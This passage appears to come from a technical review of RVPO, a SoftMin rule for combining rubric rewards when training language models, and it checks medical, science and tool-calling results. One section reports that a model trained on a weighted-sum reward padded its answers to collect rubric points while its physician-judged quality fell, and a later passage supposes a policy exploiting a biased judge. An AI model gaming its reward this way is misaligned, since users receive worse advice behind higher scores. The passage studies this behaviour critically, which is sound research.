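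SoftMin also scores a group lower on average when its criteria conflict. If all the criteria agree about every response, the group averages 0. If two criteria are unrelated and half the responses pass each one, the group averages about −0.33 at $k = 2$. Standardising over the batch removes the overall shift but not this difference between prompts. Montero and colleagues point out that the shift is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change how those responses rank. The shift may still make individual updates noisier.

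### One response at three values of k

Suppose a prompt has three criteria and the model writes ten responses (ten instead of 16, to keep the numbers round). Two responses mention a rare drug interaction, five give the right advice about when to see a doctor, and eight use plain language. After standardising, a response scores +2 for passing the first criterion and −0.5 for failing it, +1 or −1 on the second, and +0.5 or −2 on the third.

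Response A mentions the interaction and gives the right advice, but isn't in plain language, so its scores are (2, 1, −2). At $k = 0.5$, the three exponentials are 0.37, 0.61 and 2.72. Their average is 1.23, whose logarithm is 0.208, and dividing by −0.5 gives a SoftMin of −0.42. At $k = 2$, the exponentials are 0.02, 0.14 and 54.6, and the SoftMin is −1.45. As $k$ grows, the SoftMin approaches the lowest score, −2.

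Response B misses the interaction but passes the other two criteria, so its scores are (−0.5, 1, 0.5).

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (GDPO) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| SoftMin, k = 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| SoftMin, k = 2 | −1.45 | −0.04 |
| Minimum | −2 | −0.5 |

GDPO ranks the two responses equally. SoftMin ranks B higher, and by a wider margin as $k$ grows. For A, SoftMin puts 74% of the weight on the plain-language criterion at $k = 0.5$ and 99.7% at $k = 2$.

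But B missed the hardest criterion, while A missed the easiest. SoftMin penalises A severely because eight of the ten responses met the criterion it missed. Standardised scores are low only relative to those of other responses, so failing a criterion that nearly every response fails lowers the SoftMin result very little. Montero and colleagues say that SoftMin automatically gives priority to difficult criteria because the lowest-performing objective is inherently the most difficult for the policy, but this isn't generally true of standardised scores.

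Without standardising, A and B would tie under SoftMin too, since both pass two of the three criteria.

### Medical training at three model sizes

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 300 steps while raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2. They tested each model every 50 steps on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table gives the revised results for the largest model, where 1 is a perfect score.

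| Method, 14B model | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO leads by 0.047 at the best checkpoint and by 0.175 at the end, so most of its final lead comes from not collapsing late in training. A designer who tests every checkpoint and keeps the best would gain much less from switching to RVPO. The best scores are slightly inflated for every method, because HealthBench is used both to select the checkpoint and to score it.

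SoftMin isn't the only method with this advantage at the smaller model sizes. The plain minimum does about as well as RVPO with 3 billion parameters, and the explicit variance penalty (the average minus a multiple of the spread between criteria) and the single holistic rating do about as well with 7 billion. The holistic rating most weakens the case for RVPO, because it needs only one judgement per response, while RVPO needs up to 17, or up to 272 for a group of 16 responses. SoftMin itself adds less than 1% to the training time of GDPO, but that comparison doesn't cover the difference between using separate verdicts and using a holistic rating.

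The 14B result is the fairest test of the method. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for $k$ based on its HealthBench score at 7B, then used it at the other two sizes without further tuning.

It's less clear that averaging caused GDPO's collapse. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.000005, taken from Gunjal and colleagues, who had trained on a single reward. Training on a summed rubric reward doesn't always collapse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 during medical training, also over 300 steps but at a fifth of that learning rate. The model and algorithm were different, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a lower learning rate might have prevented some of GDPO's collapse without changing the aggregation rule.

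### What a HealthBench score leaves out

The same study shows that a model can improve on HealthBench while giving worse answers. It also scored the models on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that weren't used in training. These criteria measure whether a response gets the main decision right for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The table shows how the scores changed with the reward.

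| Training reward | Physician-consensus criteria | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Single holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to write about four times as much and to earn points by covering things nobody had asked about. When told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. A version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 on the physician criteria, so length alone wasn't the main problem.

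The reward in the third row uses the same criteria with the same wording, but gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. This is equivalent to taking a product or a minimum within each group. Changing the aggregation therefore recovered about a third of the loss, which supports the general argument against compensation. But the holistic score again did at least as well, and none of the three rewards in the table came close to the untrained model on the physician criteria.

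RVPO's HealthBench results correspond to the last column. They show that its responses meet more of the criteria, which isn't quite the same as giving better medical advice.

### Science questions and tool calls

For science, Montero and colleagues trained on about 20,000 graduate-level prompts with their own rubrics and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge. The test has only 198 questions, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the differences between methods fall within that margin. The test may also be a poor match for the training, since choosing the correct option doesn't require a response that satisfies many criteria.

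The tool-calling experiment has just two rewards. One is a continuous score for calling the right tool with the right parameters, and the other is 1 if the call follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. The models have 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and $k$ is always 1. The table shows average accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard over five runs.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model |
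|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| GDPO | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Explicit variance penalty | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| RVPO | 71.9% | 80.4% |

RVPO and GDPO perform equally well at 1.5B, and their 0.3-point difference at 3B is smaller than the typical variation between runs, about 0.4 points.

The rules did differ during training. With GRPO, the 1.5B model's formatting didn't begin to improve until about step 25 of 117, because the larger correctness reward dominated the total. GDPO improved it sooner but levelled off before every call was in the right format. RVPO learned the format faster, came closer to full compliance, and varied less from run to run. SoftMin is meant to produce this behaviour, since it gives a correct call in the wrong format little credit for being correct. The better formatting didn't lead to higher accuracy on the leaderboard, so it matters mainly to a designer who has a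 limited training budget or whose system rejects badly formatted calls.

### Choosing and raising k

RVPO applies SoftMin to standardised scores, so $k$ doesn't depend on the original units of the rewards. This makes $k$ easier to choose, but the results are still very sensitive to it. The table shows HealthBench scores for the 7B model, with one run per setting.

| k | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
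|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 rising to 2 | 0.214 | 0.132 |
| 0.25 rising to 1 | 0.209 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 rising to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 rising to 5 | 0.198 | 0.139 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

A constant $k$ of 5 reaches the highest peak, but that run loses more than half of its score by the end. Scores decline substantially under every constant setting. Montero and colleagues therefore start with a low $k$, which keeps the rule close to an average while the model acquires general ability, and then raise it steadily to make the rule stricter. They say the plain minimum fails because only the worst criterion affects the update and the worst criterion keeps changing, so training swings back and forth between criteria.

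The explanation for raising $k$ is plausible but doesn't fit the whole table. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 gave the worst result, which they attribute to starting too strictly. Yet the run with $k$ fixed at 2 was stricter from the beginning and did much better. There is also no obvious reason why a constant 0.5 should have a worse peak than both 0.25 and 2. Much of this is probably random variation between runs, which a sweep with one run per setting can't separate from the effect of $k$.

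The chosen schedule, 0.5 rising to 2, has by far the highest final score of the eleven settings. The top setting in a noisy sweep is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score overstates what a designer should expect. The five-seed results are therefore more trustworthy, but they cover only the chosen schedule, so they don't show that it is better than, say, 0.1 rising to 2.

Montero and colleagues suggest a constant $k$ of about 1 for a small, fixed set of rewards, and a $k$ that starts low and increases for many rewards. Even this advice depends on the task, since the schedule they used in the science experiment, 1 rising to 2, ended at zero in medicine. The explicit variance penalty was no easier to tune, because its results also rose and fell irregularly as its coefficient changed.

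### Priorities between criteria

A rubric might label advice to call an ambulance as essential and a reminder to drink water as optional. Gunjal and colleagues give these labels weights of 1 and 0.3. In its standard form, RVPO multiplies each verdict by its weight and then standardises the result, which cancels the weight. Scores of 0 and 0.3 have the same standardised values as scores of 0 and 1, so the two criteria count equally. They also count equally in GDPO, but the weighted sum and the holistic rating take the labels into account.

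Montero and colleagues also tried applying the weights after standardising, again with single runs of the 7B model.

| Method | Weights cancelled (best, final) | Weights kept (best, final) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.198, 0.026 | 0.213, 0.213 |
| RVPO, 0.5 rising to 2 | 0.230, 0.204 | 0.192, 0.078 |

Keeping the weights helped GDPO and hurt RVPO. In these runs, an ordinary weighted average of standardised scores finished slightly ahead of RVPO, 0.213 to 0.204, and showed no sign of collapse. One run is weak evidence, but this alternative is easy to try and worth putting through the same five-seed test.

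Montero and colleagues attribute RVPO's decline to small weights, which compress the scores on minor criteria so that SoftMin ignores them too early. Multiplying a score by its weight inside SoftMin also reverses the criteria's priorities when a response passes them. Suppose a response fails an essential and an optional criterion, each with a standardised score of −1. The weighted scores are −1 and −0.3, and at $k = 2$ a small change in the essential score correctly matters about 14 times as much as the same change in the optional one. If the response instead passes both with standardised scores of +2, the weighted scores are 2 and 0.6. The optional score is now lower, so SoftMin gives it about five times as much influence as the essential one.

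Placing the weights outside the exponentials avoids this:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_j w_j e^{-kZ_j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

An essential criterion then has more influence than an optional one with the same standardised score, whether the response passes or fails both. Montero and colleagues mention weighted versions of RVPO as future work.

### When the judge is unreliable

In the corruption test mentioned earlier, Montero and colleagues randomized half the labels on the weakest reward dimension. That dimension then received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 2.10 times under the plain minimum.

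SoftMin gives a noisy criterion extra weight because random verdicts are unrelated to the others. Suppose half the responses pass each of three criteria. The first two always agree, while the third passes or fails at random. SoftMin at $k = 2$ gives the third criterion 96% of the weight when it is the only failure, about 1% when it is the only pass, and one-third when all three agree. Its average share is 41%, or 1.23 times an equal share, although it carries no information about the response.

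The random labels in the test were independent for each response, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit them. But it could learn to exploit a judge that consistently scores long or confident answers too high, and SoftMin protects against that no better than it does against the over-optimistic predictors in the drug experiments.

Isolated judging mistakes may be worse than heavy corruption of one dimension. Suppose all 16 responses meet all 17 criteria, and the judge wrongly marks one response as failing one criterion. That response's standardised score on the criterion is −3.9, and all its other scores are 0. The mistake lowers the response's aggregate score by 0.23 under an average, but under SoftMin by 0.60 at $k = 0.5$ and by 2.46 at $k = 2$. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time would make, on average, between two and three mistakes in the 272 verdicts on such a prompt.

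Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a related problem with putting criteria on a common scale. A judge separates good responses from bad ones more sharply on some criteria because it is more decisive about them. The researchers used the correct labels to rescale the judge's scores so that every criterion separated good and bad responses equally. With one judge, this lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, although they had expected better rankings. The share fell partly because stretching an indecisive criterion's scores also stretches its errors.

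This result doesn't apply directly to RVPO, which divides by the spread of the scores and uses yes-or-no verdicts. For such verdicts, Fan and colleagues found only small changes, in opposite directions on the two datasets. But the result is still a reason to doubt that putting scores on equal scales always helps, and SoftMin makes any errors that rescaling enlarges more harmful.

### Where the gains could come from

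Without added noise, RVPO gave the weakest dimension 1.009 times an equal share of the weight, almost exactly what GDPO would give it. On average, the method hardly shifts any weight towards the most neglected criterion, although Montero and colleagues describe it as shifting effort towards such criteria.

Standardising explains most of this, because it removes most of the information about how hard each criterion is. In the example with ten responses, if passing one criterion is unrelated to passing another, the criteria that 20%, 50% and 80% of responses pass get average shares of about 36%, 35% and 29% at $k = 2$. The hardest criterion gets slightly more than a third, which is far less priority than the minimum of the raw scores would give it.

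A criterion's average share of the weight can hide large shifts in weight within individual responses. Response A had nearly all of its weight on one criterion, and another response could have nearly all of its weight on a different criterion. SoftMin may therefore help by discouraging lopsided responses, even if no criterion gains weight on average. That would fit the tool-calling experiment, where the problem was a correct call in the wrong format.

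The medical scores on the five qualities that HealthBench scores separately give mixed support to the idea that RVPO improves weak dimensions. These scores are from the best checkpoints of single runs in the first version.

| Quality | GDPO, 7B | RVPO, 7B | GDPO, 14B | RVPO, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 47.0% | 45.1% | 40.7% | 48.5% |
| Following instructions | 32.5% | 30.1% | 25.8% | 32.1% |
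| Accuracy | 30.0% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 36.4% |
| Awareness of context | 18.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 22.0% |
| Completeness | 11.1% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 18.4% |

At 7B, the two highest scores fell a little and the three lowest rose, as the explanation predicts. At 14B, every score improved, and communication, already the highest, improved the most. That looks like better training overall rather than a shift of effort from easy qualities to hard ones.

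The gains at 14B more likely come from how differently SoftMin treats unusual successes and unusual failures. Under an average, a response that meets a criterion most others miss gets a large bonus, which can offset failures elsewhere. SoftMin nearly removes that bonus but keeps the penalty for failing a criterion most others meet. Training then pushes the policy less toward rare successes and more toward keeping what already works, which could explain why its score holds up late in training. SoftMin could also weaken the incentive to pad answers, but only if the padding makes the response fail some other criterion. Comparing the length of RVPO's and GDPO's answers, and scoring both on the physician-consensus criteria, would test this directly.
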